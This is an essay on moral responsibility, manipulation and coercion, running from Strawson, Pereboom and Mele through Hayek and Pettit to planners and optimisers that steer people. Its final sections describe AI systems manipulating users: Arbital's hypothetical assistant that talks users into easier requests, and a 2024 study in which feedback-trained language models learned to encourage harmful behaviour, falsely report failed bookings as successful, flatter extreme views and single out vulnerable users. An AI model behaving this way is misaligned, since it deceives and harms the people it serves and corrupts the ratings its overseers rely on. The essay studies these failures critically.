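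P. F. Strawson described the difference in "Freedom and Resentment", a 1962 lecture that McGeer (2014), in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, counts among the most influential papers on moral responsibility of the past half-century. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, you resent it. If you learn it was an accident, you stop resenting the person but still treat them as someone who could have wronged you. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings reactive attitudes, because they respond to the good or ill will people show us. With a very young child or someone who is severely mentally ill, we may suspend these feelings altogether and see a person "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson called this the objective attitude, and thought we could also take it towards ordinary adults for a while, for instance when making policy.

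Planners model people as they model rivers. In 1955 the mathematicians James Lighthill and Gerald Whitham published a two-part theory, the first part on floods in long rivers and the second on traffic on crowded roads. Using such a model doesn't commit a planner to the objective attitude, just as a doctor can look up survival rates and still care what the patient thinks. How the planner reacts when people object matters more. If residents write to say that the site is unfair, the planner can consider whether they are right, or can treat the letters as another flow and try to keep it below the level that would worry councillors.

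A planner who does the second is taking the objective attitude, and looks evasive if they then blame the shoppers for the ruined street. When choosing the site, the planner treated the shoppers' conduct as a fixed feature of it, and began treating them as responsible adults only when somebody had to take the blame. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since people can be both predictable and responsible. Jonathan Bennett tried to work out how far the two attitudes exclude each other, and why, and admitted that he had failed.

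*The Objective Attitude* defends the less gloomy view that some attitudes philosophers usually contrast with the objective one are compatible with it. A planner could then manage people without being cold towards them. But fondness isn't enough, because residents, unlike a river managed by an engineer, can complain about how they are managed, and they need a planner who accepts that.

According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Strawson's central argument was that no general thesis could give us reason to abandon the reactive attitudes. His main example was determinism, which says that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Some philosophers have used stories about powerful manipulators to argue that determinism does give us such a reason.

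### Plum, Ernie and Natalie

De Marco and Cyr set out the two best-known arguments of this kind in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Derk Pereboom's argument has four cases, and in each one Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know it will lead him to kill White, which he wouldn't otherwise have done.
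2. Manipulators program Plum in advance to reason in the same way.
3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society that teaches him to reason like this.
4. Plum comes to reason like this through ordinary causes in a deterministic world, and nobody manipulates him.

In every case Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility, such as responding to reasons and approving of the desires he acts on. Pereboom says that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. So he isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and if determinism is true, neither is anyone else.

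Alfred Mele's zygote argument rests on one comparison. A goddess called Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into Ernie and that Ernie will bring the event about. Many people think Ernie isn't responsible for doing so. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote came about in the usual way. If Ernie isn't responsible and that difference is irrelevant, then neither Bernie nor anyone else in a deterministic universe is responsible for what they do. Carlsmith's Bob, whose creator knew he would choose joy over paperclips, is in much the same position as Ernie, but Carlsmith concluded that Bob is as free as anyone.

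A comparison by De Marco and Cyr suggests that these people's responsibility doesn't depend on whether somebody designed them. In another of Mele's cases, Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists replace her values with a killer's while she sleeps. The next day she kills a neighbour. De Marco and Cyr compare her with Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm over her house and also kills a neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible, then Sally's excuse can't be that psychologists caused the change. Her excuse is more likely that her values were replaced without giving her any chance to resist. The psychologists are seriously to blame, but their blame doesn't settle whether Sally is responsible, and she would have been just as badly off if the storm had changed her.

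Some philosophers accept that the manipulated person is responsible. Harry Frankfurt held that the freedom of a choice doesn't depend on where the conditions that led to it came from, so the neuroscientists would make no difference to Plum's freedom. Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's argument in reverse, saying that an open-minded person should start with the fourth case, be undecided about whether Plum is responsible, and, if the cases really are alike, be undecided about the first one too. He adds that new parents and religious converts sometimes change radically without having foreseen or controlled it, and we don't usually excuse what they do afterwards. On his view, Sally is as responsible for the killing as anyone else with her values would be, but she isn't responsible for having become that sort of person.

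Others deny that the cases are alike. Some of them say the victim is not responsible because the influence bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values, while others say it is because she was subject to another agent's will. Neither explanation excuses all three of Sally, Natalie and Ernie.

| Explanation | Sally (psychologists) | Natalie (storm) | Ernie (designed before birth) |
|---|---|---|---|
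| Something bypassed the person's control over her own mind | Excused | Excused | Not excused, since he had no mind to bypass |
| Another agent manipulated the person | Excused | Not excused | Excused |

Gideon Yaffe's version of the second explanation fits Rousseau's tutor very well. A manipulator who wants someone to think in a certain way will put her back on course if she strays, while someone shaped only by bad luck can stray. The manipulated person therefore has fewer possible lives open to her. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, object that Sally seems no more responsible if the psychologists die as soon as they have finished. They also mention Frankfurt's story of a neuroscientist who stands ready to make a man choose a certain way but never has to, because the man does so by himself. Most people think this man is responsible,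 even though he couldn't have ended up doing anything else, so another person's power to correct someone isn't always enough to excuse them.

All this manipulation is far more drastic than anything a city planner could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it global manipulation, as distinct from everyday guilt trips and flattery, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are related. One of Mele's milder cases helps connect them. Carl has promised himself that he won't eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge for one, and Carl gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele thinks that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack can't depend on whether the urge came from the messages or from his stomach. If that is right, the man who dreads being late is probably responsible for taking the bridge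 after reading his message, though he can still resent the planner for sending it.

### Experiments on blame

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw tested whether people blame a wrongdoer less when somebody else intended the wrong. They recruited 78 adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Everyone read about a government that destroys its own country's farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal food and kill people. In one version the government planned all this to start a war, and in the other it destroyed the food by accident. Neither version suggests that the workers know what the government intended.

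People blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid. Average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 4.35 in that version and 5.32 in the other, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. A second study of 334 people kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. People blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the village the government had in mind (3.89) than for attacking a different one (4.27). The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations, but any difference is striking because the workers' situation was the same.

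A later study of 300 people, which used four different stories, found the same drop in blame, from 5.15 to 4.20. Phillips and Shaw asked some participants about the situation, and they didn't rate it as a stronger cause when somebody had created it on purpose. This suggests that people don't blame the workers less because they imagine them under more pressure when the government has planned the raid. The other participants were asked about the government, or its equivalent in the other stories, and agreed more strongly that it had *made* the wrongdoers act when it had intended the wrong.

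The basic result held up across several of Phillips and Shaw's own studies, though all of them used American volunteers judging strangers in short stories. In the manuscript, the averages for the third study contradict the sentence that reports them, so it is safer to rely on the others. Phillips and Shaw suggest that the result matters for entrapment, where a defendant claims that government agents induced a crime he wouldn't otherwise have committed. American courts have concentrated on the defendant's intentions and the strength of the temptation, but jurors may also care whether the agents meant to tempt him.

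*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) tested which part of manipulation has this effect. It reports seven experiments with 480 people each, again through Mechanical Turk, using six stories. In one, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into the coffee of a businessman below. The businessman jumps up, knocks over the table and kills another man. The experiments varied what the tourist and the businessman knew and wanted. Participants rated each one's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

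The businessman's rating did not differ significantly depending on whether a person or an animal had set things off, whether that person had acted on purpose, or whether he had foreseen how the businessman would react. The tourist's aims and methods did affect the rating. The table gives average ratings across all six stories for the person in the businessman's position, in versions where he means to kill.

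| What changes about the tourist | Businessman's rating before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| He wants the businessman to jump up, instead of merely foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| He also wants Cedric to die, instead of merely foreseeing it | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill, instead of a nut that splashes him with hot coffee | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The third change is to the route of influence. Both tourists want Cedric dead, but one alters the businessman's surroundings and the other alters his mind. Altering his mind instead of his surroundings lowered the businessman's rating by 1.79 points, over three times as much as either change of aim. In their ordinary judgements, then, people rate someone who responds to altered surroundings well above the scale's midpoint of 4, and someone whose mind has been altered below it.

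We should be careful about applying this to the fitted messages, because the experiment compared hot coffee with mind control, and a traffic warning is very different from a drug that makes people want to kill. Murray and Lombrozo also excluded about 120 to 200 further people from each experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension question or repeating an internet address. Still, the results broadly agree with earlier work. Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013 and found different ratings for each. Only direct manipulation brought the average rating below the midpoint, and a brain tumour that had the same effect as a manipulator excused people less.

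Murray and Lombrozo think this is a problem for the manipulation argument. People deny responsibility only when something has bypassed the agent's normal reasoning, and determinism by itself doesn't do that. Pereboom could answer that people are mistaken about the later cases, and no survey could show him to be wrong.

### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

If responsibility were a fixed amount, the businessman could have less only if the tourist had more. A planner could then reduce its own share by leaving people as free as possible, because more of the responsibility would fall on them.

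Phillips and Shaw tested a version of this idea on 405 people. They asked whether the drop in blame for the wrongdoer was better explained by the belief that the third party had acted wrongly or by the belief that the third party had made the wrongdoer act. Only the second belief explained the drop. In their study of the two villages, blame for the workers fell while blame for the government stayed almost the same (6.05 and 6.01). This is good evidence against a fixed sum of blame, though the analysis of the 405 people relies on correlations between answers, so it can't prove what caused what.

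Murray and Lombrozo found that people divide responsibility to some extent. In three of their experiments, people held the tourist less responsible when the businessman was more fully the author of the death, even though the businessman acted later and couldn't have influenced the tourist. But when both men wanted Cedric dead and the tourist used only hot coffee, people evidently held both largely responsible, rating the tourist 5.90 out of 7 and the businessman 5.42.

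Examples give better reasons than surveys do for rejecting the idea that responsibility is a fixed sum. The storm reduces or removes Natalie's responsibility without making anyone else more responsible. Total responsibility can also grow. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of a terrible crime, and the killer is no less guilty for having been hired. If guilt were a fixed amount, a murderer could reduce his own by recruiting accomplices.

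Compensation does work like this, which is probably why the idea is tempting. Suppose a shopkeeper loses £90,000 and two parties are both liable. If one pays her £60,000, the other owes at most £30,000, because she can't recover more than she lost. But the first party was not necessarily twice as much to blame.

A person and an optimiser can both be fully responsible for the same result, but they may be responsible for different things. If a driver races to a new bridge and hits a child, he is responsible for his driving, and the planner is responsible for sending traffic past a school. The planner would still be responsible even though the driver acted freely, and the driver could not excuse himself by saying that the planner had foreseen the accident.

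The residents who deserted the old street are much less to blame. They chose freely, but they didn't owe the shopkeepers their custom, and buying bread elsewhere isn't wrong. The planner chose the site, so we can't conclude that nobody was responsible for the ruined street just because no resident did wrong. If the planner knew what would happen to the shops, the shopkeepers can reasonably ask why it had to be that site and whether the city will help them move.

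## General rules and the power to change them

The shopkeepers on the old road could complain because a planner had picked the site that ruined them. A planner might hope to avoid such complaints by setting general rules instead of singling out particular streets. The city could publish a toll per mile and a minimum width for new roads, for example, and let residents, builders and bus companies do as they liked within those rules. Everyone could find out the rules in advance and make their own plans.

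### Hayek on laws and natural obstacles

The economist Friedrich Hayek made one of the best-known cases for this use of power in *The Constitution of Liberty* (2011), first published in 1960. He still thought changing people's surroundings could be harmful. He defined coercion as controlling someone's environment or circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, they must serve another person's ends instead of following their own plan. The coercer has to threaten harm and intend to bring about certain conduct, so someone who blocks your way in the street or borrows the library book you wanted hasn't coerced you.

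On this definition, a rich person can be less free than a poor one. Hayek's example is a courtier who lives in luxury but has to come whenever his prince calls. The courtier may be less able to live his own life than a peasant.

Hayek accepted that the state coerces people when it threatens to punish them, but he thought this did little harm if the rules were general, known in advance and the same for everyone. He saw little difference between a man knowing that a bonfire on his living-room floor will burn his house down and knowing that he will go to jail if he sets fire to his neighbour's house, since both help him to foresee the results of what he does. Hayek argued that laws are like the natural obstacles people already plan around, as long as people can avoid the situations in which the law would punish them.

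Hayek argued that a general rule isn't simply the lawgiver's will in another form, because lawgivers don't know whom their rules will affect. He describes a true law as "laid down in ignorance of the particular case", and someone who doesn't know that you exist can hardly be using you for their own ends. Where the state has to call on particular people, as it does for juries, he favoured drawing lots. He also thought that rules that bind their makers and allow no exceptions would seldom forbid much that people reasonably want to do.

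*Hayek's Conception of Freedom, Coercion, and the Rule of Law* (1980) objects to Hayek's comparison of human laws with laws of nature. Someone who jumps from a ten-storey building will fall regardless of what anyone has decided. A driver who runs a red light pays a fine only if legislators have forbidden it there and a police officer catches her. Hayek could reply that he was comparing how people use their knowledge of the two kinds of law, and that a driver can plan around a traffic law without caring who made it. This is a good reply while the law stays the same, but legislators can amend a traffic law, unlike gravity. As the example of Rousseau's tutor showed, depending on things rather than people may mean little when a person arranges the things.

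### The owner of the spring

Hayek thought private owners could sometimes coerce people too. Suppose people settle at an oasis with two springs, expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. One spring then dries up, and they must do whatever the owner of the other demands or die of thirst. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion. But he thought a famous painter who charges an enormous fee coerces nobody, because people can do without a portrait. The terms of a service could be coercive, in his view, only if someone needed it to survive or to preserve what they most valued.

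His remedy for such a monopoly was to make the owner charge everyone the same price, and he said we have learned to restrain the state in the same way. The price might still be cruelly high, but the owner could no longer demand money from one settler and obedience from another, depending on which each was least able to refuse.

In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, a 1961 article reprinted with Hayek's reply, Ronald Hamowy (1981) argues that Hayek's definition of coercion covers ordinary refusals to trade. Hayek had said that a hostess doesn't coerce her guests by insisting on a certain style of dress. But suppose a guest values his social standing above almost everything else and can't get a dinner jacket in time. The host then controls something the guest most values. If the host invites him on the condition that he washes all the silver and china afterwards, the definition seems to count their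 agreement as coercion, even though both entered it willingly.

Hamowy also asks what a reasonable price for the water would be. If it means a competitive price, nobody can work it out when there is only one seller. An owner who considers the spring sacred and refuses to sell any water isn't trying to make the settlers do anything, so on Hayek's definition he doesn't coerce them, although he leaves them worse off than an owner who charges too much would.

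In *Freedom and Coercion*, Hayek (1981) replied that he had left a condition unclear. A coercer must also make the other person worse off than they would have been if the coercer had done nothing. The host's invitation only gives the guest another option, however unpleasant its terms, so it can't be coercion. This condition rules out coercion in the party and painter cases, but it makes it harder to explain why the oasis owner is coercing anyone, because an offer of very expensive water also gives someone without water another option.

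Hayek admitted that the distinction was difficult to state exactly. He thought that people in desperate need had a right to count on certain services, such as water in the oasis or an urgent operation that only one available doctor could perform. The owner and the doctor should have a duty to help, with normal payment from those who can afford it. If they insist on unusual terms, they leave the other person worse off than he was entitled to be. This gives the right answer about the spring, and it implies that the owner of the sacred spring has a duty to sell. But it makes coercion depend on people's rights, just as Nozick made voluntariness depend on them. In his book, Hayek had warned against defining coercion as interference with rights or legitimate expectations, because those were among the arrangements meant to prevent coercion.

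A very powerful agent is likely to resemble the owner of the spring in the oasis more than the painter. If it controls the roads, the jobs and the water, people can't turn down its terms and go elsewhere. Hayek quotes Leon Trotsky's remark that in a country where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation. Even on Hayek's view, such an agent would have to do more than treat people politely and publish its prices to avoid coercing them.

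Hamowy also objected that general rules can be terrible. A law that enslaved every man for two years at some point between the ages of 18 and 36 would apply equally to all men, and Hamowy pointed out that conscription, which Hayek accepted, was such a law. Hayek answered that conscription might be necessary to prevent worse coercion by an invader. He added that he had never meant generality to be the only test, since rules that authorise coercion must also serve the general purpose of preventing worse coercion.

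He didn't want to drop the demand for general rules and allow whatever coercion was necessary, because an official would then have to judge each time what was necessary, leaving people at the mercy of that official's opinion. He admitted that general rules could still oppress a dissenting group, especially over religion. His argument is therefore much better at showing how rules protect people from favouritism and whim than at showing that the rules will be good.

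### Gravity and gods

Yudkowsky reached a similar proposal by asking how an AI far more capable than people could help them without taking over their lives. *Free to Optimize* begins with *stare decisis*, the principle that courts follow earlier decisions. Yudkowsky had assumed that courts did this just out of respect for the past, and was surprised to learn that the purpose was to make the law predictable, so that people could sign contracts and make choices knowing the legal consequences. On this view, judges are giving people a stable setting in which to improve their own futures, rather than trying to make the world perfect.

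The improved rules he wants from a powerful helper would work the same way, because people could understand them and use them for their own purposes. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that the rules should be the same for everyone, and that a good initial choice of rules should make the world better without any pressure on individual lives. For example, it considers making the penalties for mistakes more proportionate. Someone who touched a hot stove might still get a painful blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they looked away for two seconds.

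Yudkowsky prefers rules because people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes. They know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build wings. But people pray even if there are no gods, and they would certainly pray to anything that resembled one. A farmer who might get rain by asking for it has less reason to dig a well and more reason to practise asking. People would have the same kind of reason to petition the AI that gave a man $250 because of what it expected him to earn.

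One reader makes the same point about welfare in a comment on the essay. The reader would rather have fixed rules that pay a set amount each week for a set number of weeks than an official who decides how much each person deserves or whether the money would make them lazy.

Yudkowsky's case for general rules differs from Hayek's, though another reader remarks that Hayek had already made the whole argument. Hayek thought lawgivers should keep to general rules because they couldn't foresee the details of people's lives. If that were the only reason, an AI that could foresee them should give up rules and decide each case on its merits. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to such an AI because it rests on people's wish to steer their own lives.

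A further comment is that good rules might be too complicated to understand. The laws of physics are fairly simple at the lowest level, but the things people want to improve are not. A rule that knives can cut bread but never people would need something to recognise people and decide whether to make an exception for surgeons. The commenter fears that running such rules would require an intelligence of its own, and that people would end up living in a world controlled by an alien mind, even if a fairly friendly one.

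A reply to this comment says that rules only have to be simple for people to understand. Judges reason in very complicated ways, yet most of us find their decisions easier to predict than the results of Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, because we can imagine ourselves in the judge's place. An AI could find rules that everybody understood, even if its reasoning was too complicated for anyone to follow.

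That is probably possible for many rules, but existing legal systems aren't encouraging. Yudkowsky gives them a failing mark because nobody can even know all the regulations. One commenter proposes that anybody should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Another replies that a law can't be both unambiguous, which takes complicated language, and clear to ordinary people, which takes simple language. A short rulebook would leave many hard cases, and whoever settled them would be making the individual decisions that the rules were supposed to replace.

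### The kind ruler

Hayek saw that a legislature can't keep rules stable by passing a law, because it can repeal any law it has made. He thought the rule of law would last only while the public and its lawmakers believed in it. He also quotes the medieval jurist Henry de Bracton, who described complete serfdom as not knowing in the evening what service one must do in the morning. If a city announced new tolls every night, commuters would be unable to plan even if the tolls were general.

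Smaller risks also accumulate over time. Suppose the planner has an independent 5 per cent chance of rewriting the tolls each year, and a commuter takes out a twenty-year mortgage on a house because the nearby crossing is cheap. The chance that the tolls will last as long as the mortgage is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, it would be about 82 per cent.

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks commuters have a complaint even if the planner never changes anything. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he draws on the Roman idea that free people can make a standard range of choices as they wish, protected by law, whatever others want them to do. A slave lacks this freedom no matter how much the master allows. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Laitinen,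 in *Broader contexts of non-domination*, describes a tradition running from the ancients to Rousseau that shares this idea.

Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* gives the example of Nora and her husband Thorvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Thorvald has the power to decide whether Nora may leave the house, whom she may see and which church she may attend. But he adores her and lets her do as she likes. If freedom only requires that nobody interferes, Nora is free.

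Pettit thinks this can't be right, because Nora could then make herself freer by flattering Thorvald. He makes a similar objection to the view that people are free when nothing frustrates their wishes. As IEET's *Freedom* explains, a prisoner could then free himself by learning to want only what the warden allows. Flattery and resignation don't end someone else's power over you, though they may be sensible ways to live under it. This also explains why Yudkowsky was right to worry about prayer. A kind god that might step in at any moment gives people the same reason to please it that Nora has to please Thorvald.

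Pettit counts only some obstacles as domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he distinguishes hindrances that merely reduce what people can do, which he calls vitiating, from those that impose someone else's will on their choice, which he calls invading. A landslide that closes a road only reduces what a commuter can do. A planner who closes the same road to make her use the bridge leaves her the same routes, but also imposes a decision about where she should go.

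Pettit adds that a hindrance doesn't make a person's choice less free if the hindrance is subject to that person's own will. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell him not to return it without a day's notice. When he refuses to hand it over tonight, he is doing what you asked. Hayek's rule-maker can limit people's choices without dominating them if they control the rule-maker in something like the way you control your friend.

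So Pettit would object to a kind rule-maker who could rewrite the rules at will, however good the rules were. A promise not to rewrite them wouldn't satisfy him, since the rule-maker could break it. Other people would have to hold some of the power. For example, an elected council might have to approve toll changes, commuters might be able to challenge them in court, and voters might be able to remove the planner. According to *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Pettit holds that suitable laws track citizens' "avowed interests", and that democratic laws may even make people freer.

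John Stuart Mill would have disagreed with part of this. Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, explains that Mill thought coercion could reduce someone's freedom of choice even when it dominated nobody, and that Pettit takes his own account to refute that view. A driver fined for parking under a fair and democratic law may side with Mill, because she still can't park there even though nobody dominates her.

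A rule-maker could also give up the power to change the rules. This would stop it from dominating people through future changes, but then nobody could correct its mistakes. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that courts had already made a similar trade by choosing to be consistent even if that meant repeating their errors. It would be safer if the people who live under the rules controlled how the rules change.

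### Is unused power enough to make people unfree?

Giving that control to the people creates another problem. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people must be able to resist its government if the government is not to dominate it, but a people strong enough to do so can also dominate any individual. If a planner answers to 100,000 commuters, each commuter depends on what the other 99,999 might decide. They could vote to close her road, even if they have never considered it. If the mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, it seems no arrangement could make everyone free.

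Pettit could reply that Thorvald can act as soon as he changes his mind, while the commuters would first have to find one another and agree. This is a good answer about a scattered crowd, but people who can restrain a powerful government are probably organised enough to act together against one of their own.

*Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes a simpler explanation of what is bad about domination from the philosopher Ian Carter, who argues that dominated people are less free because, other things being equal, they are more likely to suffer constraints. Nora has reason to worry because Thorvald might fall out of love. The commuters have very little to worry about from one another because a vote against one person's road is so unlikely. This view avoids counting every conceivable alliance as a threat, and it fits the case of the commuter's mortgage well.

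It also implies that a ruler who was certain never to interfere would take away no freedom. Some people will accept that, especially if the certainty comes from something firmer than the ruler's mood. Others will think that Nora still has a complaint, because she depends on her husband's permission and he doesn't depend on hers. That complaint may be about inequality more than freedom. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people in such relationships object to being placed below someone else. Pettit's reply to Kolodny defends the connection with freedom, but a commuter could object to the planner's position on either ground.

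### A general rule with particular people in mind

An early twentieth-century German tariff set a special duty for brown or dappled cattle raised at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month each summer above 800 metres. It named no country, but Swiss cows met these conditions, and the special duty was no use to Danish farmers.

A planner with good forecasts could write many rules like this. Suppose the city bans cars more than twelve years old from the old road before 9 a.m. The ban applies to everyone, including the planner, and lasts ten years. But the planner chose the twelve-year cutoff because it would affect 400 drivers from one district, who would then take the bridge and leave the old road clear for everyone else.

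This fails Hayek's main test for a true law, because the planner knew whom it would affect. But a planner with good enough forecasts knows that about every rule, even the most innocent, so none of its rules could pass.

Such a planner could also pass another of Hayek's tests. He accepts rules for special groups if people both inside and outside the group think the distinction is justified. He takes majority support on both sides as good evidence that the distinction serves everyone. If only those inside favour it, it is a privilege, and if only those outside do, it is discrimination. So the ban is probably discrimination if most owners of old cars oppose it. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom, Coercion, and the Rule of Law* asks how legislators could know what majorities of people they have never met would think. This is a serious problem for Hayek's ignorant lawgiver, but the planner could use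 its forecasts or, better, ask the drivers.

A rule can leave someone badly off even when majorities inside and outside the affected group support it. The same critique gives the example of an abortion ban with such support, which still coerces a woman who wants an abortion. Hayek's demand that rules bind their makers doesn't help much either, because a planner with a new car loses nothing from the car ban, and an AI that never drives would lose nothing from any traffic rule.

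The ban looks better by Yudkowsky's standards, since it is short, stable and the same for everyone. A driver can understand it and buy a newer car. Yet the planner was clearly optimising the lives of those 400 people, and did all of it before the rule came into force. Is there any limit to how much a planner can steer people this way?

A short rulebook does limit how far a planner can tailor rules to individuals. Suppose the planner can include or leave out each of twenty clauses, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions. The planner wants twenty people each to do a particular thing, and under any version each person independently has a 50 per cent chance of doing it. Any one version then has about a one-in-a-million chance of working on all twenty, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one version will. With forty people, that chance falls to about one in a million.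 Short rules therefore make it very hard to arrange everybody's life individually, but they don't protect a few people whom the planner especially wants to influence, or a group like the 400 drivers, whom a single clause can influence together because they all have old cars.

Longer rules give the planner more room to fit them to individuals. One of Yudkowsky's readers suspects that American tax law is so hard to follow because lawmakers want to hide advantages for people they like. Frequent changes have a similar effect. If the planner could rewrite all twenty clauses every month, it would make 2,400 yes-or-no choices in ten years. Short, stable rules are therefore useful even for people who never read them.

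Pettit's account allows a rule-maker to know whom a rule will affect. A council may know which drivers speed past a school and set a limit there because of them. The account requires that the people under the rule share control over how the council makes it. Pettit suggests asking whether those who lose could see the result as tough luck, or would have good reason to see it as the work of a will set against them. His account suits an agent with excellent forecasts better than Hayek's does, because Hayek requires rule-makers not to know whom their rules will affect. Simpson could still object that the rest of the city can outvote 400 drivers.

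The drivers would also need to know why the planner chose twelve years. Suppose the city presents the ban as a measure against exhaust fumes and keeps the forecast secret. The drivers can still go to the hearing, appeal to a court and vote against the planner at the next election, but they will argue about fumes instead of the forecast.

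## How pursuing an outcome leads to steering people, and how to remove the incentive

The planner who set the twelve-year cutoff knew what it was for, but a city can also end up steering its residents without anyone having decided to. Suppose it hands its traffic lights and travel alerts to a program whose only goal is to shorten the average journey time. The program tries small changes and keeps the ones that help. Retiming the lights helps a little, but exaggerating the delays in the alerts helps more, because nervous drivers stay at home and the roads are clearer for everyone else. The program therefore sends more of these alerts. It ends up steering drivers because their decisions affect the average journey time.

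The incentive is more direct when the score depends on what people say. Yudkowsky calls this problem user maximisation. Arbital's *User maximization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes a hypothetical AI that chooses whichever policy makes the user's instructions most likely to be carried out. If the policy can affect the instructions, the AI can raise that probability by getting the user to give easier ones.

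For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to check a long report, a task at which the assistant succeeds 60 per cent of the time. It could start at once, or it could first suggest that the report hardly needs checking. If it made the suggestion, half the time the user would ask for a one-line summary instead, a task at which the assistant succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

| Chance of carrying out | If it starts at once | If it first talks the task down |
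|---|---|---|
| Whatever the user ends up asking for | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79 |
| The original request | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 |

Only the formula in the first row rewards the assistant for changing the user's mind. In Arbital's terms, the instructions are a variable inside that formula, while in the second row they are a constant outside it. The drawback of treating them as a constant is that if the user learns that the report is out of date and wants something else, an assistant scored on the original request has no reason to switch.

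### Learning what people are like and making them easier to predict

Online platforms have a similar choice when they predict what people will watch or click on. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes between making these predictions more accurate by learning what people are like and doing so by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video site might learn that a viewer loves cooking programmes, then steer her by showing her so much cooking that she hardly watches anything else.

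The difference can be put in a formula. Write φ for the platform's old system and θ for a new one. *R*(φ, θ) is how often the new system would be wrong about people as they are under the old one, and *R*(θ, θ) is how often it is wrong about people as they become once it is running. Then

*R*(θ, θ) = *R*(φ, θ) + [*R*(θ, θ) − *R*(φ, θ)].

This holds for any numbers, but it separates learning from steering. Suppose the viewer picks cooking 60 per cent of the time and the new system always predicts cooking. It would be wrong about her present tastes 40 per cent of the time, so the first term is 0.4. If months of cooking recommendations lead her to pick cooking 90 per cent of the time, the system is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. The term in brackets is then −0.3, and that improvement comes entirely from changing her.

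In what Hardt and colleagues call ex-ante optimisation, a company trains its system on past data and so optimises only the first term. In ex-post optimisation, the company takes into account how people will respond to the new system, as the planner who picked Bridge B did. It can do this by trying versions on live users and keeping whichever performs best. The engineers who run such trials can steer people without knowing it, because the results don't show whether a version did best because it fit viewers as they were or because it changed them.

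How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this its performative power and define it as

*P* = max over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ E[*d*(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))].

Here *f* is an action the firm could take, *n* is the number of people and the sum runs over each person *u*. *z*(*u*) describes what the person does now, *z*_f(*u*) what they would do after *f*, and *d* the distance between the two. E is the expected value. Performative power is the largest average change in people that the firm could cause with a single action. Suppose a site with four viewers has only two possible actions, both redesigns of its front page. One would change the viewers' daily minutes of political videos by 0, 0, 10 and 30, an average of 10, and the other would change everyone's by 5. The site's performative power over political viewing is then 10 minutes.

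A firm with little performative power can't gain much more from steering people than from learning, as long as small changes in people change its errors only slightly. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly that can treat each user differently has the most performative power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Even two firms may have none if their services are perfect substitutes. *Performative Prediction*, a review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also connects steering with power in digital markets.

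Performative power, like Pettit's domination, measures what a firm could do, whether or not it does it. Unlike domination, it doesn't depend on whether the people affected control the firm or would welcome the change. A platform that could get everyone to sleep an hour more has as much performative power as one that could get everyone to sleep an hour less. High performative power is therefore a reason to look at a firm's goals, but it doesn't by itself show that the firm is doing anything wrong.

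### Language models trained for approval

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers. If users can rate an answer highly for a bad reason, training may teach the model to give them that reason. In the best-known early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small models that already had safety training and trained them further to win approval from users simulated by other language models.

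In one of the four settings, users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use, and some gave high ratings to answers that encouraged the behaviour. In another, an assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. The other two involved advice about harmful actions and questions about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to encourage harmful behaviour, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and agree with extreme political opinions.

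Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This is to be expected, because encouraging everybody would have lost the approval of the other 98 per cent, so a model scored best by telling the two groups apart.

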